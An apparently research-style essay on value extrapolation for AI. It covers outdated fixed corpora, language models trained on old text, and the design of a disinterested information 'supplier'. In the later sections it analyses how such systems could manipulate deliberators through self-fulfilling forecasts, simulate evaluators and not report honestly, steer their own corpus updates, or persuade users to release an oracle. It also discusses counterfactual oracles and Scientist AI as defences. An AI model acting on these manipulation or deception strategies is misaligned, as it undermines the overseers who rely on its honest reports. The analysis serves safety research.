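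The 40 per cent figure does not apply to every field. According to *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, leading cancer journals published 495 randomized trials of established practices between 2009 and 2018, and 64 of them (13 per cent) were reversals. But this count excludes cases that a systematic review had refuted. Neither figure is a yearly rate of decay. Researchers have more reason to test practices they doubt, so untested practices may be sounder on average.

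A sceptical panel reading a medical library from the year 2000 could notice that some treatments rested on weak evidence, but it could not tell which of them would fail. Learning about most of these failures would not change the panel's values, since finding out that a heart drug does harm is no reason to stop wanting heart patients to live.

### Surgery on newborn babies

Some corrections affect moral judgments. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s in which 77 per cent of newborns having an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart received only muscle relaxants, or muscle relaxants with nitrous oxide. Muscle relaxants keep a patient still but don't relieve pain, and nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic.

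In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a comparison of 16 premature babies having this operation. All received nitrous oxide, and some also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies who didn't get fentanyl had raised stress hormones for up to 24 hours after surgery. They also had more complications and needed more help with breathing.

Accounts differ on what doctors had believed before. *Changes in Physicians' Perceptions and Practices on Neonatal Pain Management* describes a prevailing belief that newborns felt no pain because their nervous systems were immature. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, reports that many clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. *Neonatal Pain in Very Preterm Infants* mentions both beliefs.

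Doctors who thought babies felt nothing were wrong about whom an operation could hurt, and those who feared the drugs were wrong about how to treat a patient safely. The fentanyl trial gave both groups reason to change their minds. The babies' hormones suggested that they were responding to pain, and their recoveries suggested that fentanyl did more good than harm. Neither group needed a new moral principle. A doctor who had always thought it wrong to cause needless pain could keep that view and stop accepting surgery under muscle relaxants alone.

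The research did not change practice by itself. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, also credits Jill Lawson, who spoke publicly about her premature son's open-heart surgery without anaesthesia after he died. Clinicians were slow to act on the findings, according to *New techniques, new challenges*. Babies had always cried when something hurt them, and idealized deliberators with a corpus from 1980 might have given that more weight than the medical profession did and decided that the risk of causing agony was not worth taking. They could still have reached the right answer, but the fixed corpus would have lacked the best evidence for it.

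### Models trained on old text

A language model trained only on text from before a given date is the closest thing to a working fixed corpus. Researchers can ask it moral questions and examine its answers.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at something similar. The researchers gathered 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and made two models for each century, to stand in for the people of the time. They then tested whether an AI could keep up with changing values or anticipate them. In the test of anticipation, an AI trained on the preferences of one century after another and scored points for resembling the later centuries. The best result, 31.7 out of 45, came from a method that adopted each century's preferences in turn. The best method that projected past trends forward scored 31.3. The results, which Qiu and colleagues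 call exploratory, do not support the hope that extending the trends in an old corpus could make up for its age.

The ProgressGym models were also trained on modern text. Each began as Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and was then trained further on text from its century. Another modern model had corrected some of that text and translated archaic English into modern English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, warns that a model trained on present-day text may bring today's knowledge and norms into its account of the past, however carefully someone tunes it. Training a model from scratch on old text avoids this problem in principle.

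Several groups have now trained language models on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. One of the largest is Talkie, released in 2026, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on English text published before 1930.

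*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model. Each model completed twelve unfinished sentences adapted from old survey questions, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Other subjects included contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage. The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve.

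This contrast is partly a product of the design. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, so they made it choose one. The two models differ in size and training as well as in the date of their text.

Another comparison better isolates the effect of the training text's date. Talkie's developers trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of training compute. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on passages from 1831 to 1930 by checking whether each gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the false or anachronistic ones. On questions about what a writer in a particular position would have said, Talkie picked the authentic answer 24.9 per cent of the time and the modern model 13.6 per cent. So old text does give a model something of its period. But when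 models had to write their own answers, those trained on old text did worse than commercial ones, and no model tested was fully persuasive.

It is harder to tell whose values such a model reflects. Yakura and colleagues checked eight of Talkie's verdicts against the oldest Gallup polls on the same questions, and five matched the majority. Coin flips would produce at least five matches more than a third of the time. The polls date from the mid-1930s or later, so some mismatches may reflect changes of opinion after Talkie's cutoff. Yakura and colleagues say that the model does not represent what "people in 1930" believed, because those who could write and publish were not typical. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, are similarly cautious about their model, TypewriterLM. Nearly 98 per cent of its training text comes from a collection of books at Harvard's library.

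A corpus can include text written after its cutoff date, and much of its text can be far older than that date. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to journals and other serials that the library had dated by the year the series began, which let later volumes pass the filter. They add that modern social values could also have leaked in and would be hard to detect. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports the opposite problem in Talkie, which sometimes names Herbert Hoover when asked for the current president of the United States and once named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. A procedure that takes the most common view in a corpus may therefore return one that people had abandoned before the lock.

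These experiments also have a more basic limit as evidence about value extrapolation. Talkie completes a sentence in the way its training makes likely. Nobody gives it a year to think, confronts it with objections, or asks what it would conclude after learning more. Its answers are evidence of the opinions from which a deliberation using a 1930 corpus might start, but little evidence of where it would end. A better test would have models that differ only in their cutoff dates reason at length about the same moral question, then check whether their conclusions converge. Present models may be too weak for this test. TypewriterLM recalled at most 6.2 per cent of a list of events from before its cutoff, and Talkie recalled 34.5 per cent, when they had to give the right year and some correct detail.

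### Old ends, current means

A defender of the fixed corpus can accept all this and reply that the deliberators would use the corpus only to decide what to want, while the AI would use current knowledge to work out how to achieve it. If they conclude that Fred should have the diamond, it doesn't matter that their catalogue lists the wrong box, because the AI can check where the diamond is. If they want heart patients to survive, the AI can read the latest trials.

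In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a machine that acts on what a person would conclude after extensive reflection. Even after that reflection, the person may not know an empirical fact, such as the exact weight of Mars. If the machine needs the fact and asks what it should do, Christiano says, the right answer may be "an experiment". One could define the person's judgment to include the results of every possible experiment, but the machine would still have to run the experiment before it could act on the result.

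This is a good answer to many missing facts about means, and it covers most medical reversals. But it requires the deliberators to state their conclusions as ends, and people's opinions seldom come in that form. Two of Talkie's completions show the difficulty. It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful" because, it said, racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage. It called spanking a misbehaving child justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour. Both verdicts sound like values, but the reasons it gave are claims about consequences, which current evidence might overturn. (The reasons may not explain why the model produced the verdicts, since it wrote them afterwards.) An AI that took these verdicts as ends would pursue them whatever the evidence showed. To prevent this, deliberators would have to trace each opinion back to what they want for its own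 sake, and an error in the corpus could mislead them at any step.

Facts about who can suffer are a harder test, because they help determine the ends themselves. Suppose deliberators used a corpus from 1980 whose medical books described newborns as unable to feel pain, and so concluded that surgeons should spare only adults and older children from pain. An AI with current medical knowledge would become very good at sparing those patients. It would also know that newborns feel pain, but it would have no instruction to spare them.

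The deliberators could avoid this by making the end conditional. They could ask the AI to prevent needless pain in any creature that can feel it, and leave it to find out which creatures can. The AI would then protect newborns as soon as it learned of Anand's results. This version also keeps much of the lock's protection, because the AI cannot change whether newborns feel pain by choosing what to read.

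But somebody must define what counts as feeling pain, and new evidence can make an old definition ambiguous. *The fetal pain paradox* reports that by 16 to 20 weeks of gestation, fetuses react to invasive procedures with large rises in stress hormones, and that painkillers blunt this response. Whether the response amounts to pain is still disputed. An AI could know all these measurements and still need to be told whether a hormonal response is enough to count as pain. Deliberators in 1980 had little reason to address this question, because the work that made it pressing came later.

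The same gap would affect the insect panel. Suppose the lock came before two favourable findings, both about behaviour, and the deliberators asked the AI to count insects' interests if insects can suffer. If their test for suffering covers only the structure of the nervous system, which all eight older findings concern, the AI will set the two new findings aside and remain at 0.50. If the test also covers behaviour, the AI will reach 0.80. The choice of test, which the designers may regard as a technical definition, therefore determines whether the AI counts insects' interests.

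Conditional ends therefore work best for facts the deliberators can foresee. Ten uncertain yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and idealized deliberators might have time to consider them all. But they cannot write a condition about a fact nobody has thought of. They could instead give a general instruction to do what they would have wanted had they known the facts, but this is the "knew more" clause again, and someone would have to decide which facts to supply.

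Christiano's remark does not fill this gap either, if the corpus stays closed. An experiment could reveal something to the AI that would have changed the deliberators' ends, but the deliberators would never learn of it. Christiano's machine avoids the problem because its designers can keep adding new observations to its records and consult the person's judgment again, which would require opening the corpus.

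### How often to open the corpus

The designers could compromise by opening the corpus on a schedule, adding what people have learned, and locking it again. Each update would make the corpus less out of date but give someone a chance to steer the deliberation's result. A simple calculation shows the tradeoff between these two risks.

Let the corpus cost *a* units of harm per year for every year it is out of date, so that a corpus three years old does harm at a rate of 3*a* a year. Let each update bring an expected steering cost of *c* units. If the designers update every *T* years, the corpus is on average *T*/2 years old, and they pay the steering cost once every *T* years. The yearly cost is then

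*aT*/2 + *c*/*T*.

Waiting longer raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the slope *a*/2 − *c*/*T*² is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/*a*).

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 8, the best interval is √16, or four years.

| Years between updates | Staleness cost per year | Steering cost per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
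| 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The numbers are invented, but because the formula uses a square root, the designers can misjudge the costs considerably without choosing a terrible interval. If they estimate *c* at 32 when it is really 8, they will update every eight years instead of every four, and the yearly cost will be 5 units instead of 4. They should update more often if discovery is faster and less often if the danger of steering is greater. If both costs quadruple, the best interval stays at four years but the yearly cost rises from 4 to 16.

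The formula assumes that staleness grows at a steady rate. If it levelled off at 2 units a year, perhaps because the ends-and-means reply covered everything else, the designers would do best never to update, since their total loss would be at most 2 units a year, less than under any schedule in the table. Staleness could also jump, as when a single finding shows that a whole class of patients can feel pain. A fixed schedule would then leave the AI acting on the old view until the next update, however urgent the correction.

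It also treats the steering cost as the same for every update, whatever the interval. But a longer interval means more new material for the designers to check and more time for anyone who wants to plant some. Once the AI knows that the designers will open the corpus in four years, it also has a reason to influence what people publish in the meantime, like the agent whose goal depends on what an envelope will contain in an hour. The original lock no longer protects against that influence.

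The most serious failure is a steered update that cannot be undone. The formula assigns every update the same expected loss of 8 units, however badly the earlier ones went. But whoever steers one update might use it to control all the later ones, for instance by changing the rules for admitting new material. If each update carries a 1 per cent chance of this, updating every four years means 25 updates in a century and a 22 per cent chance of losing control permanently. Updating every ten years reduces that chance to about 10 per cent. To account for this risk, *c* should include the value of everything that would follow. If that value is large enough, the best interval under the formula is centuries long.

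Refusing to update can also have irreversible consequences. An AI that wrongly concludes from an old corpus that a species cannot suffer might breed trillions of its members or wipe it out before anyone corrects the mistake. The designers could reduce both dangers by forbidding the AI to take irreversible steps on questions where its corpus may be out of date, but they would have to identify those questions without knowing what later research will find.

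## Building a supplier with no stake in the outcome

The designers could let the deliberators question a separate system, the supplier, that keeps learning about the world, instead of closing the corpus. The insect panel might ask whether injured insects guard their wounds. The supplier answers from current research, and the panel then asks something else or reaches its conclusion. In 1988, a supplier could have told deliberators about the fentanyl trial, which a corpus from 1980 could not contain. The designers train the supplier so that its reward does not depend on what the panel concludes, hoping this leaves it no motive to behave like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

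The supplier must also be independent of the AI whose goal the deliberation defines. If that AI could rewrite the supplier's program or fill its sources with misleading articles, it could influence its own goal through the supplier's answers. Designers can lock the program, as they would lock a search tool, but a supplier that keeps learning will learn from a world in which the AI is already acting. Its information will be more current than a fixed corpus, but also easier to contaminate.

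### Preference, reward and incentive

"No stake" can mean that the supplier has no preference about the conclusion, receives no reward that depends on it, or has no incentive to influence it. A supplier can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

An entomologist on a fixed salary earns the same whatever the panel decides, but she may badly want it to protect insects, and that preference gives her a reason to slant her answers. A gambler who has bet on the verdict has a reward that depends on the conclusion. If he cannot communicate with the panel or affect it in any other way, though, he has no incentive to try to influence it. A forecaster whom the designers pay for accuracy may not care about insects, but if they ask him to predict the panel's decision, he gains from making the panel easier to predict.

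The designers of an AI supplier choose its reward, but its preferences come out of training and may differ from what they intended. If the designers assume that the system will pursue its reward, they can examine its incentives before training it, because those incentives depend on the reward and on what its answers can affect.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to detect an incentive of this kind with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a box for the agent's decision, a diamond for the score the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for every other variable. An arrow means one variable directly affects another, and arrows into the box show what the agent knows when it decides.

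They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means of getting a better score. For the supplier, let *U* be the score and *X* the panel's conclusion. Let *X*_d be the conclusion the panel would reach after hearing some answer *d*. Now imagine that the supplier gives its usual answer but the panel concludes whatever it would have concluded after hearing *d*. Call the resulting score *U*(*X*_d). The supplier has the incentive if, for every optimal way of answering,

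E[*U*(*X*_d) | what the supplier knows] ≠ E[*U* | what the supplier knows].

In other words, the panel's conclusion makes a difference to the score, and the supplier's answer makes a difference to the conclusion.

Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the score. Without such a path, the incentive is absent however strong the individual effects are, so the designers do not have to measure those effects.

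The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. The designers can remove the incentive to change the user's opinions by instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. That model must not learn the effect of earlier posts on the user. One way to ensure this is to train it on posts that people saw individually.

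The same check applies to several ways of scoring a supplier.

| What determines the supplier's score | Path through the panel |
| --- | --- |
| The panel's rating of the answer | Answer → panel's opinion → rating |
| Accuracy of a forecast of the panel's conclusion | Answer → conclusion → score |
| Accuracy of a forecast of how many insects people will farm | Answer → conclusion → AI's actions → number farmed → score |
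| Total accuracy on this question and later ones | Answer → panel's opinion → next question → score |
| Agreement with a laboratory result already on file | None |

If the farming forecast sways the panel, it can change the number of insects being forecast, because a powerful AI will act on the panel's conclusion. This effect is easy to overlook because the question sounds purely factual.

The method has limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues point out. It does not compare the strength of incentives, and it requires designers to know the causal structure, so one arrow missing from the causal diagram can make a dangerous design look safe. It also does not cover side effects. A supplier that answers from laboratory files will still influence the panel, and may mislead it by accident, since it has no incentive to avoid misleading phrases.

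### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the panel asks how likely it is to end up endorsing the view that insects' interests count, and gives the answer some weight. A forecast of 0.9 would make endorsement 90 per cent likely and a forecast of 0.4 would make it 40 per cent likely, so either would be accurate if given.

The designers score the supplier by squared error, counting endorsement as 1 and rejection as 0. The expected errors are

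0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the forecast of 0.9, and

0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24 for the forecast of 0.4.

The supplier does better with 0.9, so it makes endorsement likely. It has no view about insects, and nobody who checks its record will find a fault. The example also meets the formal definition of an incentive. If the supplier said 0.9 but the panel behaved as though it had heard 0.4, the expected error would be 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49 instead of 0.09.

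Squared error normally rewards honesty. If the forecast is *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected error is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

A forecaster that cannot affect *q* cannot change the second term, so it can only minimise the first, which it does by reporting *q*. A scoring rule is called proper when, as here, reporting one's real belief gives the best expected score. When the forecast affects *q*, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by pushing the panel towards certainty, and it may accept some inaccuracy to do so.

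Suppose the supplier forecasts endorsement with probability *p*, and the panel moves a quarter of the way from 0.7 towards that forecast, so the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25 × (*p* − 0.7). The only accurate forecast is 0.70, which has an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 0.80 raises the true probability to 0.725 and has an expected squared error of 0.205, the lowest available. A supplier scored on this error therefore has an incentive to overstate the chance of endorsement by 7.5 percentage points.

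Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this is the normal case. For any strictly proper rule, under which only the real belief gets the best score, they construct situations in which there is a single accurate forecast but the forecaster prefers an inaccurate one. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as the panel does above. They also prove that if the relation between forecasts and outcomes is smooth and drawn at random in a suitably general way, then with probability 1 no accurate forecast is optimal, except possibly one that gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

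If there is a known limit on how strongly a yes-or-no forecast can affect the outcome, designers can choose a proper scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to accuracy as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any such rule, the penalty for a given mistake must vary enormously from one probability to another. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where mistakes were heavily penalized.

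With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do even this. If the panel may endorse, reject or remain undecided, some error is unavoidable, and as the forecast's influence weakens, the error shrinks at best in proportion. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear effects, the best forecast under a squared-error rule differed from the truth by 0.10 on average, measured as the distance between the two lists of probabilities. These simulations are toy cases, and nobody knows how strongly a panel of idealized deliberators would respond to a forecast.

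Even perfect accuracy doesn't settle whether to report 0.9 or 0.4. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each prove accurate if published. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 0.1, the forecast under which the bank would probably survive.

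Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss training methods that treat the outcome as given. At each step, the system predicts what happened after its last forecast and ignores the effect of the new one. If the panel moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast it hears, a first forecast of 0.50 leads to 0.65, then 0.69, and eventually the accurate answer, 0.70. The system no longer picks among accurate forecasts to improve its score. But where both 0.9 and 0.4 are accurate, a system that starts at either one will stay there. The starting forecast then largely determines what the panel concludes, and an engineer might set it without much thought.

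### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) remove all of the forecast's influence from the score. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. As a worst case, they assume that it is extremely intelligent and that at least one answer it could give would persuade its users to release it.

In their design, the counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. When this happens, an automatic system waits to see what the truth turns out to be and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

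*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle can gain only when nobody reads its answer, so it reports what it expects *F* to be in that case. Manipulating readers earns it nothing.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws this as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not.

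In that 2019 paper's diagram, only the unread copy has an arrow leading to the score, so there is no incentive to influence the real world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company made a fixed profit. If people read it, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The network learned only from the unread cases. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error in the read cases stayed large, because it was predicting what each company would make if nobody read the forecast.

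For a question about the panel's own conclusion, this may be what the designers want. If the panel would endorse the view with probability 0.6 without a forecast, the oracle outputs 0.6. Under the earlier assumption about how the panel reacts, hearing this forecast raises the probability to 0.675. The forecast is then 0.075 too low for the actual panel, but the oracle did not select it for its effect on the panel.

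The design also limits what the panel can ask. If the panel asks whether a painkiller changes how injured crickets behave, somebody must run that trial whenever the answer stays hidden, or the oracle has no reason to answer well. The automatic scoring system must also resist tampering. When an answer is hidden, the designers must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

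*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the oracle plans using a model where no one reads its answer, while users can still read every answer in reality. The oracle's incentives then depend on how its designers wrote that model.

### Questions about settled facts

A simpler fix is to ask only about things that the panel's reaction cannot change. For example, the panel's conclusions cannot change whether bees in a finished experiment avoided a harmful stimulus. All ten findings in the insect case are of this kind.

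Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions where people's reactions can affect the answer, provided that the best answer stays the same. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would score best when the oracle gives no answer also scores best when it gives one. The question of which species will be the most widely farmed could pass this test even if the forecast slightly changed how many farmers chose the species it named. To apply the test, the designers would need to know roughly how people would react.

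The restriction has to cover the scoring as well as the fact. The bees' behaviour is settled, but if entomologists grade the supplier's answer next year, after reading the panel's verdict, the verdict may affect their grades. The supplier's answer could then influence its own score through the verdict, even though the question is about the past. Scoring against a result recorded before the panel asked would avoid this, but such results exist only for questions that researchers have already studied.

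The designers must also score each answer separately. A supplier that tries to maximize its total score could use an early answer to lead the panel towards questions it finds easy. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar danger with oracles that may give only short answers from an approved list, since a series of answers may be harmful even if each one is harmless. They therefore want the oracle to maximize only its reward for the current answer.

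Limiting the supplier to settled facts deprives the panel of relevant knowledge. The panel can't ask how its decision will affect the number of insects people farm, although that number may matter a great deal to the decision. Even with this limit, the supplier may look for the wrong facts.

### A supplier without goals

The repairs discussed so far change what a reward-seeking supplier can gain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building a supplier that pursues no goals, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it.

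Scientist AI has two components. The first, a world model, generates theories about what causes what and gives each a weight. The weight is the product of how well the theory predicts the data and a prior probability that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The second, an inference machine, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. Its estimate approximates the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

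Suppose the theory that injured insects feel pain and the theory that they react without feeling anything fit the data equally well. A model trained in the ordinary way may settle on either one and state it with confidence. Scientist AI should instead report its uncertainty, because the insect panel would want to know that the evidence doesn't favor either theory.

The supplier's uncertainty will depend on the language in which it writes its theories. If the theory with pain takes three more bits to state than the theory without it, its prior is eight times smaller, and the supplier gives the panel a probability of pain of 1/9, or 0.11. In a language where the other theory takes three more bits, the probability is 0.89. More data would eventually outweigh the difference if the theories made different predictions, but these two do not. The choice of language would therefore have a very large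 effect on what the insect panel is told, and the panel would not see it. Bengio and colleagues call this choice an important question and leave it open.

They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. They consider Scientist AI safe because, although it is intelligent, it can do little except output probabilities and is supposed to have no goals. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier that learns to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but one that gives double weight to a particular category does. By this standard, a supplier would have a stake in the panel's conclusion if its training penalized missing a case of insect suffering twice as heavily as inventing one.

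Several features of the design should keep the system from developing goals. Training only adjusts its parameters to fit a fixed dataset, and nothing it does in the world can improve its score. The training objective has a single best solution, so there should be one correct probability for each question and no room to choose an answer for its effect. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to steer the panel through a series of answers.

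A system that can act only by answering can still influence whoever reads the answers. Bengio and colleagues accept this objection, and accept that a purely predictive system might in effect choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. Their reply, which resembles the counterfactual oracle, is to ask for the probability on the assumption that the answer will have no effect. But if that assumption contradicts what the system has learned, it has probability zero. The probability of *A* given *B* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *B*. When *B* is impossible, this is 0/0, so any answer satisfies the training objective, and the question no longer has the single correct answer that the design relies on.

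One proposal is to have a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer would cause harm, and to withhold the answer if the risk is too high. This may be sensible protection for ordinary users. In a value extrapolation, however, the second copy would select which facts the deliberators learn, based on its risk threshold and its definition of harm. For example, it might mistake a finding that would overturn the panel's view of insects for a harmful influence.

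Another objection is that a theory might predict accurately most of the time while serving a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would take extra bits to describe, and ten more bits would make the theory 1,024 times less probable. Pursuing the agenda would also use computing power that the system needs for its predictions. This is reassuring if the agenda is added to an otherwise complete theory. But any good theory of the world must already describe people and AIs that pursue goals, so it may already contain part of what the agenda requires, and the agenda would then add fewer bits. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

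People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone should do to achieve a goal and then doing it. Deliberators could do this by accident if they asked the supplier to plan their inquiry. Bengio and colleagues warn that requests for plans may bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, even without a reward.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not test a complete system. According to the paper, more computing power should bring the network closer to the correct probabilities, but researchers had applied the underlying methods only to narrow subjects with short theories. As a nearer-term step, the paper proposes training an existing large model to generate explanatory hypotheses and using that model to check other AIs' actions. The full system would be trained from scratch, partly to avoid existing models' tendency to imitate people.

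### What the supplier knows and what it reports

A supplier with no stake in the panel's conclusion may still not tell the panel what it knows. In a 2021 report that also discusses defining an AI's goal through delegation, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

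In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to state the problem. In one example, an AI receives weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same reports and can grade its answers about them. They have no record of whether the sun was shining, so sunshine is latent for them. The AI may still have a good idea of whether it was, because sunshine affects the measurements.

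Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. A referee who trusts an excellent linesman and repeats one of his rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. They prove that, under certain conditions, the answers of a sufficiently capable AI with enough information are honest exactly when they are true. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a way to train for honesty, but somebody has to judge which answers are true.

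Suppose designers train a supplier on 1,000 questions about insects, and entomologists grade every answer accurately. The training could produce a supplier that says what it believes or one that says what the entomologists would believe, which Friedl and colleagues call simulating the evaluator. Either would score 1,000, so the designers could not tell from the scores which one they had. If the panel then asks about a behaviour that the entomologists misread but either supplier would understand, the honest supplier gives the right answer and the simulator repeats the entomologists' mistake.

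Now suppose the entomologists got 20 of the training questions wrong in a predictable way, perhaps by always dismissing signs of pain in larvae. The honest supplier scores 980 and the simulator scores 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the 20 errors were unpredictable, simulating the entomologists would bring no advantage.

The two main theorems generalise these cases. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally in training is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable AIs may produce the simulator. The proof of the second theorem compares the goal of being right with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so an AI with either goal performs perfectly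 in training, and an indifferent method might produce either AI.

"Impossibility" therefore means that such a method cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem does not show that the simulator is likely, or that an honest AI cannot emerge.

In value extrapolation, a supplier that simulated its evaluators would bring back the problem of outdated information. Suppose that doctors in 1980 who believed newborns felt no pain had trained a very capable supplier. It might have worked out from the babies' crying and stress hormones that they did feel pain, and still have told the deliberators what the doctors believed. Its answers would be as outdated as the doctors' opinions even though its store of information was current. The counterfactual oracle has a similar weakness, because its automatic scoring system is also an evaluator. Such a system can measure whether an injured cricket limps, but nobody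 knows how to build one that measures whether the cricket feels pain.

The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the AI's answers affect only its score. Designers try to meet this condition by restricting questions to settled facts, so removing the supplier's incentive to influence the panel does not make the supplier honest. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one variable, and that the AI gives a single value instead of probabilities. Without shared variables, the problem would probably be worse, because if nothing in the supplier's model corresponded to "hurts", it is unclear what an honest answer to the panel's question would be.

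The proof covers only indifferent training. Designers might be able to look inside the supplier and reward it only when it consults its beliefs about insects rather than its beliefs about entomologists. Friedl and colleagues suggest future research on feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read a network's internal workings. Training might also happen to favour honest AIs, for instance because reporting a belief is simpler than modelling an evaluator and then reporting the evaluator's belief. The theorem does not rule this out, but designers who relied on it would need evidence that their system's training favours honesty.

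They could also improve the evaluator with new instruments, each of which would let it check more of a supplier's answers. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and they could check the inference directly once Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever become observable, and whether an insect suffers seems likely to remain unobservable.

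They say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. But Bengio and colleagues' design might break the tie, because Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it. The sentence's truth would be one possible cause among others, such as the author's motives. Scientist AI could conclude that someone wrote the insect farmer's three planted studies to protect a business. It would learn by explaining the data, without needing an entomologist to grade each answer.

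This helps only if the system can tell which variable in its theories represents the truth of a sentence. A variable representing what careful entomologists believe would explain much of the same text, and the two would agree on many questions about insects. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to separate the causes of a statement. Even if it does, the panel needs an answer based on whether insects feel pain, and a short theory of what entomologists write might not include a variable for that.

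## Whether a disinterested supplier finds what matters

Suppose the designers overcome these difficulties, and their supplier keeps up with research, says what it believes and doesn't care what the panel concludes. The insect panel asks what it should know before deciding whether insects' interests count. The supplier could list true facts almost endlessly, so it has to decide which ones are relevant, how much to say about each and when to stop.

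### Relevance depends on values

A fact is relevant to a decision if learning it could change the decision. Whether it could depends on what the decider cares about.

Suppose a panel must allow or forbid cricket farming, and the supplier has time to report only one of two research results. One settles whether crickets feel pain, and the other whether the farms would save forest by replacing cattle ranches. The panel initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5, and forbidding the farms is worth 0.

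If the panel counts the pain as a loss of 6 units and the saved forest as a gain of 2, it expects farming to be worth −3 + 1 = −2 and forbids it. Learning that crickets feel no pain would raise the value to +1 and reverse the decision, but learning that the farms do save forest would raise it only to −1. If the panel instead counts the pain as a loss of 2 and the forest as a gain of 6, it expects farming to be worth +2 and allows it. Learning that the farms save no forest would then lower the value to −1 and reverse the decision, but learning that crickets feel pain would lower it only to +1.

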